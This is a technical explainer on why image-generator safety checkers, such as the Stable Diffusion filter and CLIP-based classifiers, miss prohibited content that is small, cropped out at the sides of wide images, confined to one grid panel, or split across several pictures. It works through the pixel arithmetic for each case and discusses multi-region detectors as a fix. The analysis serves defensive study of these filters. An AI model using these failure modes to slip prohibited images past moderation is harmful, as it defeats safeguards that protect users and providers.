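# How image safety checkers miss small regions, fine detail and multi-panel pictures

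## How a checker turns a picture into a verdict

An image generator is a model that produces a picture from a written description. Companies that offer one to the public usually prohibit some kinds of picture, such as sexual or violent ones, and enforce the rule at several points. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a safety document for the company's image generator, lists five: the chatbot can refuse a request, classifiers screen the text, blocklists catch particular words, the chatbot rewrites what remains, and a last classifier examines the picture. This classifier is an output checker, a model that judges a generated picture before the user sees it and can block it. Providers need one because the text doesn't reliably predict what the picture will show. OpenAI found that harmless requests sometimes produced racy pictures, and that requests its text filter had marked as unsafe could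 produce safe ones.

Many output checkers use only one small copy of the picture, which leaves out some of what the full-size version shows. They can miss prohibited content that fills a small area, sits in one panel of many, depends on fine detail, or is split across several pictures that each look harmless. Where the content is lost depends on the steps between the finished picture and the verdict.

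### From picture to embedding

Many checkers start from OpenAI's CLIP, an encoder, which condenses a whole picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the internet and their accompanying text.

The encoder expects pictures of one fixed size, its input resolution, so software first shrinks the picture to fewer pixels. This downsampling merges or discards detail, and careless resizing can also create patterns that the original lacks, called aliasing. By default, Bumblebee, an open-source library with its own version of CLIP's preparation step, shrinks the picture until its shorter edge measures 224 pixels, then keeps only the middle square, called the centre crop. Its default resizing method, bicubic interpolation, computes each new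 pixel as a weighted blend of neighbouring old ones. These defaults are typical, but whoever builds a checker can change all of them.

Next the encoder divides the square into patches. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced this design, the vision transformer, which handles small squares of pixels much as a language model handles words. For a picture of height H and width W, and patches P pixels on a side, the number of patches is

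N = HW / P²

CLIP's larger vision transformers split a picture into patches 14 pixels square, so a 224 × 224 picture becomes 16 rows of 16, or 256 patches. Each patch holds 588 values (14 × 14 pixels in three colours), which the encoder converts into a list of numbers, adding a marker for the patch's position. The lists then pass through a stack of layers (24 in the version that Dosovitskiy and colleagues call "Large"), and in every layer each patch's list takes in information from all the others. One extra list, which corresponds to no part of the picture, goes through the layers alongside the patches, and its final state is the single list of numbers that represents the whole picture.

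The contents of that list depend on how the encoder was trained. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 picture-text pairs to match each picture with its own text. A picture's embedding therefore lands near the embedding of a caption that fits it. Captions mostly mention what a picture is about, so this training doesn't directly reward the encoder for keeping information about an object in the corner that no caption would mention, though the encoder may keep it anyway.

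### From embedding to verdict

The checker now needs a score. One way to get it is to compare the picture's embedding **a** with a stored embedding **b** of a prohibited concept. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The checker that came with the image generator Stable Diffusion works this way, as Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from its code: if the similarity to any stored concept exceeds that concept's threshold, the software blacks out the picture. The other way is to train a small model that takes the embedding and returns a score. OpenAI did this for DALL·E 3, on top of a CLIP encoder that it left unchanged. Either way, the score depends on the embedding alone.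 Whatever the embedding has lost, no threshold can recover.

Lowering the threshold makes a checker flag more unsafe pictures, but also more safe ones. Suppose a tester runs a checker on 100 unsafe pictures and 900 safe ones, and it flags 80 of the unsafe pictures and 45 of the safe ones. Its true positive rate, the share of unsafe pictures it flags, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of safe pictures it flags, is 45 out of 900, or 5%. With a lower threshold, it might flag 90 of the unsafe pictures and 135 of the safe ones, which raises the rates to 90% and 15%.

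Because few pictures are unsafe, a 5% false positive rate means that most of the pictures this checker blocks are safe. If one picture in a thousand is unsafe, then out of 100,000 pictures it correctly blocks 80 and wrongly blocks 4,995, or about 62 wrong blocks for every correct one. A provider therefore can't simply lower the threshold until the checker catches small unsafe regions, because that would block even more safe pictures.

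The overall true positive rate can also hide a checker's failure to catch small regions. If the prohibited content fills most of the frame in 90 of the 100 unsafe pictures and occupies a small region in the other 10, a checker that flags 78 of the 90 and 2 of the 10 has an overall true positive rate of 80%. Its rate on the small regions is only 20%, which the tester won't see without counting those pictures separately.

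Not all published evaluations report misses and false alarms separately. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three checkers with human labels on 400 generated pictures. The Stable Diffusion checker agreed with the humans on 59.0% of them, a research classifier on 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API on 89.2%. An agreement rate combines misses and false alarms, so the 59.0% doesn't show whether that checker lets too much through or blocks too much. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) instead fixes the false positive rate at 5% and reports the true positive rate, which is 88.4% for nudity and 85.2% for violence at an early stage of generation. Its detectors read the generator's internal state rather than the finished picture, so these numbers don't transfer to output checkers, but results for output checkers can be reported the same way.

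### Four ways to lose content

A checker can miss small details because it reads a shrunken copy of the picture. When a 1024 × 1024 picture is reduced to 224 × 224, each pixel of the copy stands for about 21 pixels of the original. A line four pixels thick becomes thinner than one pixel and fades into its background. An object 64 pixels wide shrinks to 14 pixels, which is the width of one patch and smaller than the 16-pixel icon in a browser tab. Unless the object lines up with the patch borders, it straddles two or four patches and shares each with its surroundings.

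In a 2048 × 2048 picture the same 64-pixel object shrinks to 7 pixels, and if it is square it fills a quarter of a patch. An object that takes up a constant share of the frame reaches the checker at the same size whatever the resolution of the original. But a higher-resolution original can fit more legible detail into a tiny share of the frame, and the user can zoom in to see this detail, while the checker receives only a blurred version.

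The same arithmetic applies to a grid layout, which is one picture made of smaller pictures in rows and columns. In a 4 × 4 grid, each panel shrinks to 56 × 56 pixels and gets 16 of the 256 patches. A figure that takes up a quarter of its panel's width is again one patch wide.

A landscape picture of 1792 × 1024 pixels shrinks to 392 × 224. The centre crop then keeps the middle 224 columns and drops 84 on each side, so the checker receives 224 / 392, or 57%, of the width. The dropped columns correspond to a strip 384 pixels wide at each side of the original, and content there doesn't affect the verdict, even if it is large, sharp and obvious. In general, the fraction of the longer edge that a centre crop keeps is the shorter edge divided by the longer one.

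There are ways to avoid cropping out the sides of a wide picture. OpenAI's classifier could judge three overlapping crops instead of one. A documentation page on *image preprocessing* for OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, also lists a mode that shrinks the picture until its longer edge fits, then pads the empty space. This keeps the full width but loses detail. The 1792 × 1024 picture shrinks to 224 × 128, so the 64-pixel object is 8 pixels wide instead of 14.

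**Outweighed by harmless surroundings.** Content can survive both the shrinking and the crop, remain perfectly recognisable in the small copy, and still fail to move the score. A toy model makes the reason visible. Suppose the embedding were a plain mixture, with weight w on an unsafe direction and weight 1 − w on a harmless direction that has nothing in common with it. The cosine similarity to the unsafe concept would then be

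w / √(w² + (1 − w)²)

At w = 1/2 this is 0.71. It falls to 0.32 at w = 1/4 and to 0.07 at w = 1/16, the weight of one panel in a 4 × 4 grid. Real encoders don't average so evenly and can give one striking patch far more or far less than its share, so these values aren't predictions. But Rando and colleagues found a similar trend in the Stable Diffusion checker. When a picture has many details and only some are unsafe, its embedding lies quite far from the embedding of the unsafe concept on its own. They point out that this is a bad property for a safety filter, since people consider a picture explicit even if most of it is benign. One repair they propose is to segment the picture into components and check each one.

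The checker described so far judges one picture at a time. If a user obtains several pictures that are each harmless but together carry prohibited content, no single small copy or embedding contains that content. Higher input resolution and more crops don't help. To detect it, the checker would need some memory of what the user has already received.

A checker can miss a region because it crops the region out, shrinks it too much or gives more weight to its surroundings, and all three can happen in one picture. A tester can usually separate these causes by cutting the region from the original, enlarging it and checking it alone. If the checker still passes this sharp version, it doesn't recognise the content or its policy doesn't cover it. If the checker flags the sharp version and the region lay outside the centre square, cropping caused the miss. If the region lay inside the square, the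 tester can cut it from the shrunken copy and enlarge that instead. If the checker flags this blurry version too, the shrunken copy had enough pixels, but the surroundings outweighed them. Otherwise, the shrunken copy had too few pixels.

### What generators produce in 2026

Image generators can make larger pictures than those in the arithmetic above. OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, recommends 1024 × 1024, 1536 × 1024 and 1024 × 1536 for GPT Image 2.5 models. It also allows custom sizes with edges of up to 3,840 pixels, proportions of up to 3:1 and at most 8,294,400 pixels in total, though it describes anything above 2560 × 1440 as experimental. The guide states that OpenAI filters all generated images, and a developer whose request fails may learn that it was blocked at the "output" stage. Google's equivalent guide, *Nano Banana image generation*, lists a largest square of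 4096 × 4096 for Nano Banana 2.1 and proportions of up to 8:1.

The table shows what a checker with a 224 × 224 input and a centre crop would receive from such pictures. The figures are calculated for this hypothetical checker and do not describe the ones that OpenAI or Google run.

| Maker | Output size | Width of a 64-pixel object after shrinking | Share of the picture inside the centre crop |
|---|---|---|---|
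| OpenAI | 1024 × 1024 | 14 pixels | 100% |
| OpenAI | 1536 × 1024 | 14 pixels | 67% |
| OpenAI | 3840 × 2160 | 6.6 pixels | 56% |
| Google | 4096 × 4096 | 3.5 pixels | 100% |
| Google | 5504 × 3072 | 4.7 pixels | 56% |
| Google | 12288 × 1536 | 9.3 pixels | 12.5% |

The 8:1 strip keeps more detail than the large square, but seven eighths of the strip never reaches the encoder, so you can't infer one column from the other.

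### Why the inputs stay small

Checkers don't read pictures at full size mostly because it would take too much computation. Doubling the side of the input from 224 to 448 pixels raises the number of patches from 256 to 1,024. Every patch exchanges information with every other, so the number of pairs goes up sixteenfold. In *Scaling Vision Pre-Training to 4K Resolution*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the computation vision transformers need as growing with the fourth power of resolution, and consider ordinary pre-training above roughly 1,000 pixels infeasible. A 4096 × 4096 picture at full size would produce about 85,600 patches and more than 100,000 times as many pairs as the 224-pixel copy.

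At moderate image sizes, compute grows more slowly than the fourth power suggests. *DINOv2* (2023), which describes another family of image encoders, reports that training at 416 pixels takes about three times the compute of training at 224. That is close to the growth in patches (3.4 times) and far below the growth in pairs of patches (12 times), because with so few patches most of the work is still done on each patch separately. A checker with somewhat larger inputs is therefore practical, but one that reads everything at 4K may not be.

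Another reason is delay, since the user waits while the checker runs. For slow generators, I think this matters less than cost. OpenAI warns that complex requests can take up to two minutes, and a few more readings of a small picture would add little to that. But the provider pays for those readings on every picture, including the overwhelming majority that are harmless.

The builder of a checker normally takes an existing encoder, along with its input size, because training a new one takes a lot of computing (the largest of CLIP's vision transformers took 12 days on 256 graphics processors). CLIP's best model was trained at 224 pixels for 32 passes through the data, then at 336 pixels for one more. Such an encoder can be given larger pictures, but this can cause problems. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that the position markers from training may lose their meaning when the number of patches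 changes, so they have to be stretched to fit. Shi and colleagues report that encoders perform below their potential at resolutions not used in their training.

Encoders with small inputs also do well on the benchmarks people use to choose encoders. *OpenVision* (2025) reports that an encoder trained only at 84 × 84 pixels beat OpenAI's 224-pixel CLIP in one set of multimodal tests, with roughly half the pre-training compute. Shi and colleagues found that most existing benchmarks don't require 4K resolution, so they built one that does. A developer who selects an encoder by its benchmark average therefore has little reason to choose a higher resolution, and that average gives almost no indication of whether the encoder can detect a prohibited object 14 pixels wide.

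High resolution does not always require that much compute, though. Shi and colleagues pre-trained an encoder on pictures of up to 4K with 79 times less compute than the standard method would need, by reading the whole picture at 378 × 378 and then only selected regions at high resolution. They built it to answer questions about pictures, where the question indicates which region matters. A safety checker has no such question and has to find the region itself.

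## The Stable Diffusion safety checker

The developers added the output checker to Stable Diffusion's code only three days before Stability AI released the image generator to the public in August 2022. The code is public, so researchers can trace each step the checker takes to classify a picture. But the developers did not document the checker, and they published the concepts it looks for only as embeddings, not as words. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by running a long list of candidates through the same encoder and looking for matching embeddings. All 17 main concepts concern nudity or sex, and none covers violence or gore.

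### The decision rule

The checker runs the finished picture through OpenAI's ViT-L/14, a CLIP encoder with 14-pixel patches, and gets an embedding **e** of 768 numbers. It then computes the cosine similarity of **e** to each of 17 stored embeddings, **c**₁ to **c**₁₇, which CLIP's text encoder produced from single words and short phrases. Each stored embedding has its own threshold tᵢ, between 0.18 and 0.22.

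The checker also stores three "special care" concepts, **s**₁ to **s**₃, which all describe children and have thresholds uⱼ of their own. A match with one of them doesn't block the picture, but it lowers the 17 main thresholds by 0.01. The whole rule is

block the picture if cos(**e**, **c**ᵢ) > tᵢ − δ for at least one i from 1 to 17

where δ is 0.01 if cos(**e**, **s**ⱼ) > uⱼ for at least one j from 1 to 3, and 0 otherwise.

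This description follows the main text of Rando and colleagues' paper. The pseudocode in their appendix reverses the special care condition. That is probably a mistake, because it would make the checker stricter with pictures that don't resemble a child.

CLIP's text embeddings and picture embeddings lie in separate regions of the space, a known defect that *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls a modality gap. Even a fitting description therefore scores far below the maximum of 1, so a threshold around 0.2 is not as low as it looks. The scores of a blocked picture and a passed one can differ by a few hundredths.

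The checker blocks a picture that matches even one of 17 concepts, but it compares every concept with the same embedding of the whole picture, so it doesn't check the parts separately. The special care step also uses that embedding, so Rando and colleagues expect harmless surroundings to weaken that step too.

### A toy model of dilution

Suppose that harmless content scores 0.10 against some stored concept, unsafe content scores 0.30, and the threshold is 0.20. These numbers are invented. If the score of a mixed picture were the weighted average of its parts, with weight w on the unsafe part, it would be

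score = 0.30w + 0.10(1 − w) = 0.10 + 0.20w

An unsafe part with weight 0.2 gives the picture a score of 0.14, so it passes. If the same part were cut out and checked alone, it would score 0.30 and the checker would block it. Within the full picture, the unsafe part needs half of the total weight to reach the threshold. The special care reduction lowers the required weight only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.45.

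The plain average somewhat understates the score, because cosine similarity divides by an embedding's length, and mixing two embeddings that point in different directions gives a shorter one. If the embeddings of the two parts were at right angles, the score would be 0.17 instead of 0.14, and the unsafe part would need only 28% of the weight to reach the threshold. CLIP's picture embeddings tend to point in similar directions, so realistic values lie between the plain average and the right-angle case.

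There is some theory behind the idea that embeddings mix like this. Kang and colleagues asked where an ideal version of CLIP would place a picture of two objects, x and y. The embedding should be as similar as possible to both objects and as dissimilar as possible to every other object. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the other objects lie in all directions and roughly cancel out, which leaves

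**i**(x, y) = (**i**(x) + **i**(y)) / |**i**(x) + **i**(y)|

where **i** stands for the embedding of a picture. This is the toy model with equal weights and the length corrected. It describes an idealised encoder, but Kang and colleagues also observed the effect in the real one: the more objects a picture contains, the further its embedding lies from the name of any one of them. Beyond six to eight objects, pictures of random noise were about as close to those names as the real pictures were. A grid layout with many different panels is the kind of picture for which this matters most, though their test varied the number of objects and not their size.

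The evidence of dilution in the checker itself is informal. Rando and colleagues give one example in which the explicit content was one element of a larger scene and about half of the pictures passed the checker, but they did not record how much of the frame the explicit part filled.

### Object size in CLIP embeddings

The toy model doesn't specify how much weight a small region gets. The simplest guess is its share of the picture's area. Experiments on CLIP support the idea that larger regions get more weight, but not the exact proportion. For *CLIP Under the Microscope* (2025), Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues used the 3D program Blender to make about 190,000 pictures, each with two to five everyday objects from a list of 72. To test the effect of size, they made one object larger than the rest and varied its position so that location could not explain the result. They then compared each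 picture's embedding with those of single-object pictures to find which object matched most closely.

The supplement to *CLIP Under the Microscope* includes results for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the encoder in the Stable Diffusion checker:

| Objects in the picture | Closest match is the large object | Closest match is a small object | Large object's share if size made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.7% | 16.3% | 50% |
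| 3 | 74.2% | 25.8% | 33% |
| 4 | 67.9% | 32.1% | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 20% |

The last two rows may be based on very few pictures. The four-object shares are exactly what 28 matches would produce, and in the five-object test another encoder scored 50% for the large object and 50% for one of the small ones. The rows for two and three objects are more informative, and the large object clearly dominates in both.

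The embedding still retains a good deal of information about a small object that loses the comparison. Abbasi and colleagues also trained single-layer classifiers to name the objects from the embedding alone. With ViT-L/14 and two-object pictures, the classifiers named the large object correctly 99.8% of the time and the small one 41.3% of the time, compared with about 1.4% for a random guess among 72 objects. With five objects, accuracy on the small ones fell to between 15% and 20%. Part of that drop may come from the test's design, because each classifier had to name a particular one of the four small objects, and the picture may not have shown which one.

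*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports a similar result for simple computer-drawn scenes. Classifiers that identified the properties of individual objects from CLIP's picture embeddings were right about 90% of the time with two objects and about 60% with many, which is still well above chance. A checker with a classifier trained on embeddings could in principle learn to use this information, but the Stable Diffusion checker can't because it only measures how closely the embedding's direction matches each of 17 fixed directions.

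Since those directions come from text, the closest parallel to the checker is a test in which Abbasi and colleagues compared object names with photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. For OpenAI's CLIP and four objects, the name of the largest object was the best match in 51.5% of cases, against 24.9%, 13.7% and 10.0% for the other three. If size had no effect, each name would be the best match in 25% of cases. The bias is weaker here than in the artificial pictures, but it still appears in real photographs and in the kind of comparison the checker makes.

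Abbasi and colleagues argue that the bias arises because a large object occupies more patches and so contributes more to the extra list that represents the whole picture. In 8,000 pictures with one large and two small objects, the large object did receive more attention, meaning more weight when the extra list takes in information.

But a patch that shows part of a face can get far more attention than a patch of sky. The toy model is too simple because the weight w depends on the region's content and surroundings as well as its area. An explicit region that fills 5% of the frame could get much more than 5% of the weight.

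CLIP may also respond weakly to a region for reasons other than its size. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) maps which parts of a picture CLIP responds to for a given word. In a photograph of a person with a motorcycle, CLIP responded strongly to the motorcycle, treated the person as part of it, and barely responded to the person when the word was "person". The paper concludes that CLIP concentrates on the most salient object and its context. Its evidence is a handful of example pictures, which don't show how often this happens.

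Rando and colleagues suggest both checking segments separately and retraining a model such as CLIP to give explicit content more weight in the embedding. Retraining would raise w for the relevant regions without any crops, but it can't restore detail that downsampling has removed.

Another approach would be to keep the information from individual patches instead of condensing it into one embedding. Kang and colleagues compare every word of a description with every patch, and train a small network to score the resulting map. On a test of where objects are in relation to each other, accuracy rose from 30.5% to 63.7%, where guessing gives 25%. They did not test small objects or unsafe content. They also found that a word often has low similarity to the patches that show the object it names, so a developer can't simply apply the checker's 17 thresholds to each patch, and would need a new way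 to interpret the scores, such as the one the small network learns.

### Overall accuracy

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (March 2026) compared safety checkers' results with human labels. The Stable Diffusion checker agreed with the labels on 59.0% of pictures, and OpenAI's Moderation API on 89.2%. Two people labelled the pictures independently, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Their initial agreement was fairly high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.786 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the gap of 30 percentage points is unlikely to come from careless labels.

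Part of the gap may come from a difference in policy. The study counts sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content as unsafe, but the Stable Diffusion checker has stored concepts only for sexual content. A violent picture that it passes therefore counts as a miss, even if the violence fills the frame and the encoder represents it perfectly. The agreement rate also depends on the mix of pictures. If 41% of a sample is unsafe, a checker that never blocks anything agrees with the humans on 59% of the pictures.

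An older dataset gives an idea of how many unsafe pictures can fall outside the narrow policy. Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Nibbler*, ran a public competition in 2023 to find harmless-looking requests that lead to unsafe pictures. Participants submitted 1,518 pairs of a request and a picture, with pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. Five professional raters judged each pair, and they considered about 70% of the pictures unsafe, or roughly 1,070. At least three raters saw sexual content in 769 pictures and violent or graphic content in 214, and some pictures may be in both groups. A checker that caught every sexual picture and nothing else would have a true positive rate of about 72% on this set, and missing sexual content in small regions would lower that rate further.

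Quaye and colleagues tested a group of seven proprietary image classifiers, each trained for different harms, and counted a picture as flagged if any classifier gave a probability above 50%. The group caught about 86% of the pictures raters considered unsafe and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones. These rates are for the group as a whole and don't directly measure the Stable Diffusion checker's performance. The competition is also a hard test by design, since participants looked for failures and the generators already had some filtering.

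Lowering the checker's thresholds to reduce its misses would also block more harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues generated 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of them, although none was explicit. It blocked none when they replaced him with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, an unnamed man or an unnamed woman. Some abstract pictures also matched the stored concepts. These few examples don't establish a false positive rate, but they show that harmless pictures can exceed even the current thresholds.

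Neither the 2024 dataset nor the 2026 comparison isolates small regions. Both have labels for whole pictures. *Adversarial Nibbler* also labels the type of harm, but neither source records where the unsafe content is or how much of the frame it fills. A low score in either could therefore come from the policy, the resolution, the surroundings or the thresholds.

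## A 2019 pornography detector that judges eleven regions

A detector that checks the parts of a picture separately already existed when Rando and colleagues proposed the idea. Jin, Wang and Tan (2019) described it in *Pornographic Image Recognition via Weighted Multiple Instance Learning*. They built it for photographs from the internet rather than generated images, but the problem is the same. They observed that the pornographic content often fills only a small part of a picture, and that the rest may be a bed, a room or an unremarkable part of the body. A network that reads the whole picture can then confuse it with a harmless one that has a similar background and pose.

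Earlier detectors had also looked for local evidence. Some searched for skin-coloured areas, which is hard to do reliably. Others used a separate detector for each body part, which produced many false alarms because the parts are small and vary a lot in appearance. Jin and colleagues wanted regions larger than a body part but smaller than the picture.

### A picture as a bag of regions

The detector's method, multiple-instance learning, comes from drug research. A molecule can take many shapes, and only one may have the desired effect. Chemists can observe whether the molecule works but not which shape is responsible, so a learning algorithm gets one label for the whole set of shapes. In their survey *Multiple Instance Learning*, Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016) call such a set a bag and its members instances. For the detector, the bag is a picture and the instances are its regions.

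The standard assumption is that a bag is positive if at least one instance is. If yᵢ is 1 for an unsafe region and 0 for a safe one, the label of a picture with N regions is

Y = max(y₁, y₂, …, y_N)

A checker that follows this assumption blocks the whole picture if it classifies any crop as unsafe. This any-positive rule is the same as comparing the highest crop score with the threshold.

An alternative is to average the scores. *Look Closer* (2026) does this to detect AI-generated pictures, and classifies a picture as generated if the average probability over its patches is at least 0.5. Averaging makes sense if a generator leaves traces throughout the picture. But if one crop out of eleven scores 1 and the others score 0, the average is only 0.09, so averaging brings back the dilution problem.

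Wu and Xie (2023), in *Fine-Grained Pornographic Image Recognition with Multi-Instance Learning*, compared ways of combining results in a detector that cuts each picture into 16 pieces. Taking the maximum gave an accuracy of 96.6%, and a plain average gave 90.1%. A weighted average, in which the network learns how much each piece should count, gave 97.2%.

The standard assumption doesn't suit every kind of prohibited content. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of a traffic jam, which takes many cars. Similarly, a slogan and a photograph might be hateful only in combination. The any-positive rule can detect this only if at least one crop includes both.

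### Training on weighted regions

Li, Li and colleagues had already applied multiple-instance learning to pornography in 2015, in *Pornographic images recognition based on spatial pyramid partition and multi-instance ensemble learning*, treating each picture as a bag of blocks. They converted each bag into a single list of numbers and classified that, whereas Jin and colleagues trained a network to judge each region.

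To get example regions for this, they drew boxes around the explicit content in 33,000 pictures, usually fewer than ten per picture. Their software then placed windows around each box, two, two and a half or three times its size, and shifted them at random to get about 100 regions per picture. Some windows contained all the explicit content in a box, some contained part of it and some none. The partial ones matter because a crop of a new picture may also cut through the explicit content. Jin and colleagues decided against using an existing algorithm to propose regions, because the algorithms of the time looked for objects, and a body part with its surroundings is not an object. Later moderation systems learn to propose regions for the task.

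Each region gets a "degree of pornography" from 0 to 1, equal to its largest overlap with any box. The paper doesn't define overlap exactly, but it is probably the share of the box that lies inside the region. The other common measure, shared area divided by combined area, could not exceed 0.5 for a region at least twice the size of the box. Each region's weight wᵢ is its degree divided by the sum of the degrees for all regions in the picture, so the weights add up to 1.

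Let pᵢ be the network's probability that region i is pornographic. The bag probability has one part for the regions that overlap a box and one for the n⁻ regions that don't:

p⁺ = Σ wᵢ pᵢ (regions that overlap a box)

p⁻ = (1/n⁻) Σ (1 − pᵢ) (regions that don't)

p = p⁺ p⁻

Training minimises −log p, which pushes p towards 1. Normal pictures have no boxes, so training on them uses only p⁻.

Suppose a picture has four regions, with overlaps of 1, 0.6, 0 and 0. The first two get weights of 0.625 and 0.375. If the network gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, then p⁺ is 0.71. If it gives them 0.4 and 0.9, p⁺ falls to 0.59, because missing the complete example lowers p⁺ more than missing the partial one. If the network gives the two harmless regions probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, then p⁻ is 0.85.

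A drawback of the formula is that averaging over the regions of a normal picture can hide a mistake in one of them. Suppose the network gives ten regions of a normal picture a 1% probability of being pornographic and the eleventh 60%. Then p⁻ is 0.94, close to the ideal value, so training corrects the mistake only slightly. But in use, the any-positive rule with a threshold of 50% would block the picture because of the eleventh region.

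### The eleven regions

A new picture comes without boxes, so the detector can't compute the weights and uses the any-positive rule instead. It judges the whole picture, five crops two thirds as wide and tall, and five crops half as wide and tall. Each set of five has one crop in each corner and one in the centre. The detector resizes each region to 224 × 224 pixels and stops as soon as it judges one pornographic. It therefore checks all eleven regions of a normal picture unless it wrongly flags one. Even so, it processed 55 pictures per second on a graphics processor of the time.

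The 64-pixel object in a 1024 × 1024 picture is 14 pixels wide in the small copy of the whole, 21 in a two-thirds crop and 28 in a half-size crop. The half-size crop also quadruples the object's share of the area, so its surroundings have less influence. But these crops can't enlarge anything by more than a factor of two. In a 4096 × 4096 picture, the same object goes from 3.5 pixels to 7, which is still tiny.

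The two scales also cover each other's gaps. An object at the middle of the top edge straddles two of the half-size corner crops and lies outside the half-size centre crop, but two of the two-thirds crops contain it whole. The detector also resizes the entire picture instead of taking a centre crop, so it keeps the sides of a wide picture, though it may squash them.

The detector has to crop the picture before shrinking it, or the crops will show no more detail than the shrunken picture. Wu and Xie shrink the picture to 224 × 224 before dividing it, so their pieces can help against dilution but can't restore the lost detail.

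### Results on 200,000 pictures

Jin and colleagues collected 138,000 pornographic pictures and 205,000 normal ones, and kept 100,000 of each for the final test. They made the normal set deliberately difficult. About 69% of it consists of what they call scantily clad people, such as people in bikinis and men with bare chests. They also trained several other detectors on their own training pictures for comparison:

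| Detector | Pornographic pictures flagged | Normal pictures passed |
|---|---|---|
| One network, whole picture | 88.18% | 93.66% |
| Two networks combined, whole picture | 92.67% | 89.22% |
| Body-part detectors | 92.27% | 52.49% |
| Regions, each labelled safe or unsafe | 95.65% | 95.04% |
| Regions, multiple-instance learning without weights | 94.15% | 95.84% |
| Regions, multiple-instance learning with weights | 98.18% | 98.51% |

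Compared with the single whole-picture network, the weighted method reduced missed pornographic pictures from 11,820 to 1,820 and false alarms from 6,340 to 1,490. A lower threshold can't explain this, since it would have increased false alarms.

The crops may not explain all of the improvement, though, because the region methods learned from hand-drawn boxes and the whole-picture network did not. Jin and colleagues also didn't test their weighted network on whole pictures alone, so the results don't separate the benefit of judging eleven regions from the benefit of better training.

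The advantage of the weights over simpler region methods is also less certain than it looks in the table. When Jin and colleagues trained the weighted method ten times, each time leaving out a tenth of the training pictures, its accuracy on the full test set averaged 95.94%, compared with 95.35% for the simplest region method trained on all the pictures. The lead over the whole-picture network is more certain, because even the worst of the ten runs flagged 93.64% of the pornographic pictures.

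The methods ranked differently on a second dataset, NPDI, which consists of video frames. Jin and colleagues removed 1,198 frames they considered mislabelled, then measured mean average precision, which is 1 if every pornographic frame scores higher than every normal one. The weighted method reached 0.975. The simplest region method reached only 0.878, almost the same as the whole-picture network's 0.874, and the version without weights did worse than both, at 0.860. So on unfamiliar pictures, judging regions didn't help by itself, and the weights made a large difference.

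The whole-picture network is also an outdated convolutional network from the mid-2010s. *Sensitive Image Classification by Vision Transformers* (2024) found that vision transformers outperform older networks at recognising pornographic pictures. Without any crops, a current encoder might miss fewer than 12% of the pictures.

Many of the pictures that the weighted method still missed showed only a very small area of explicit content, which fits the way Jin and colleagues trained it. If "two to three times the size" refers to width, the explicit content filled a third to a half of the width of each training window. In a half-size crop, that is a sixth to a quarter of the picture's width. Anything narrower appears smaller than the examples the network learned from. Jin and colleagues don't report results by size, so we can't tell how quickly the detection rate falls as the content gets smaller.

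### Crops without context

Jin and colleagues trained three of the body-part detectors on close crops of individual body parts, and those three were right 93% to 95% of the time on such crops. But when the detectors scanned entire pictures, they wrongly flagged 47,510 of the 100,000 normal ones.

The number of crops partly explains the false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless crops and its errors are independent, 13 crops per picture are enough to produce a false alarm on about half of all normal pictures. But Jin and colleagues also tested context more directly by removing the surroundings from their own method's training regions and leaving everything else in place. They again got very poor results on normal pictures, and concluded that body parts don't look distinctive enough without their surroundings.

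A close crop of bare skin could show a shoulder, a knee or something explicit, and enlarging it doesn't make clear which. When more of the body is in view, the network can identify the part and whether clothing covers it. Jin and colleagues suspect this context is why the weighted method did even better on scantily clad people than on normally dressed ones. The method still misidentified some body parts, mostly by confusing male chests with female ones.

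The best crop therefore includes some of the area around the explicit content. A tighter crop shows more detail and reduces the influence of harmless surroundings, but it also removes information the checker needs to interpret what remains. Windows two to three times the size of the explicit content worked best in Jin and colleagues' validation tests, though the right size probably differs for other kinds of content.

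The detector couldn't properly distinguish nude artworks from pornography. A crop that shows only the figure in a painting may leave out context such as the frame and the gallery wall. The any-positive rule makes this worse, because a "safe" verdict on the whole picture can't overrule an "unsafe" verdict on a crop. Cheng, Wang and Wang's network, described in *A global and local context integration DCNN for adult image classification*, finds sensitive body parts and combines information about them with information about the whole picture before giving a verdict. It classified 96.6% of pictures correctly on one dataset and 92.7% on NPDI. Such a network can use the gallery wall to recognise a painting, but it could also learn to give harmless surroundings too much weight.

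### How crops multiply false alarms

Under the any-positive rule, every additional crop is another opportunity for a false alarm. Suppose a checker wrongly flags a share α of safe crops, and its errors on different crops are independent. The chance that it passes all n crops of a safe picture is (1 − α)ⁿ, so its false positive rate for whole pictures is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

With eleven crops (counting the whole picture as one) and α = 1%, this comes to 10.5%.

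Statisticians have the same problem when they test many hypotheses at once. *Beyond the one-way ANOVA for ’omics data* gives the formula above and also its inverse, which shows how strict each test must be to keep the overall rate at a chosen level. To hold the false positive rate for pictures at 1%, the checker's rate for each crop must be

1 − (1 − 0.01)^(1/11) ≈ 0.09%

or about one safe crop in 1,100.

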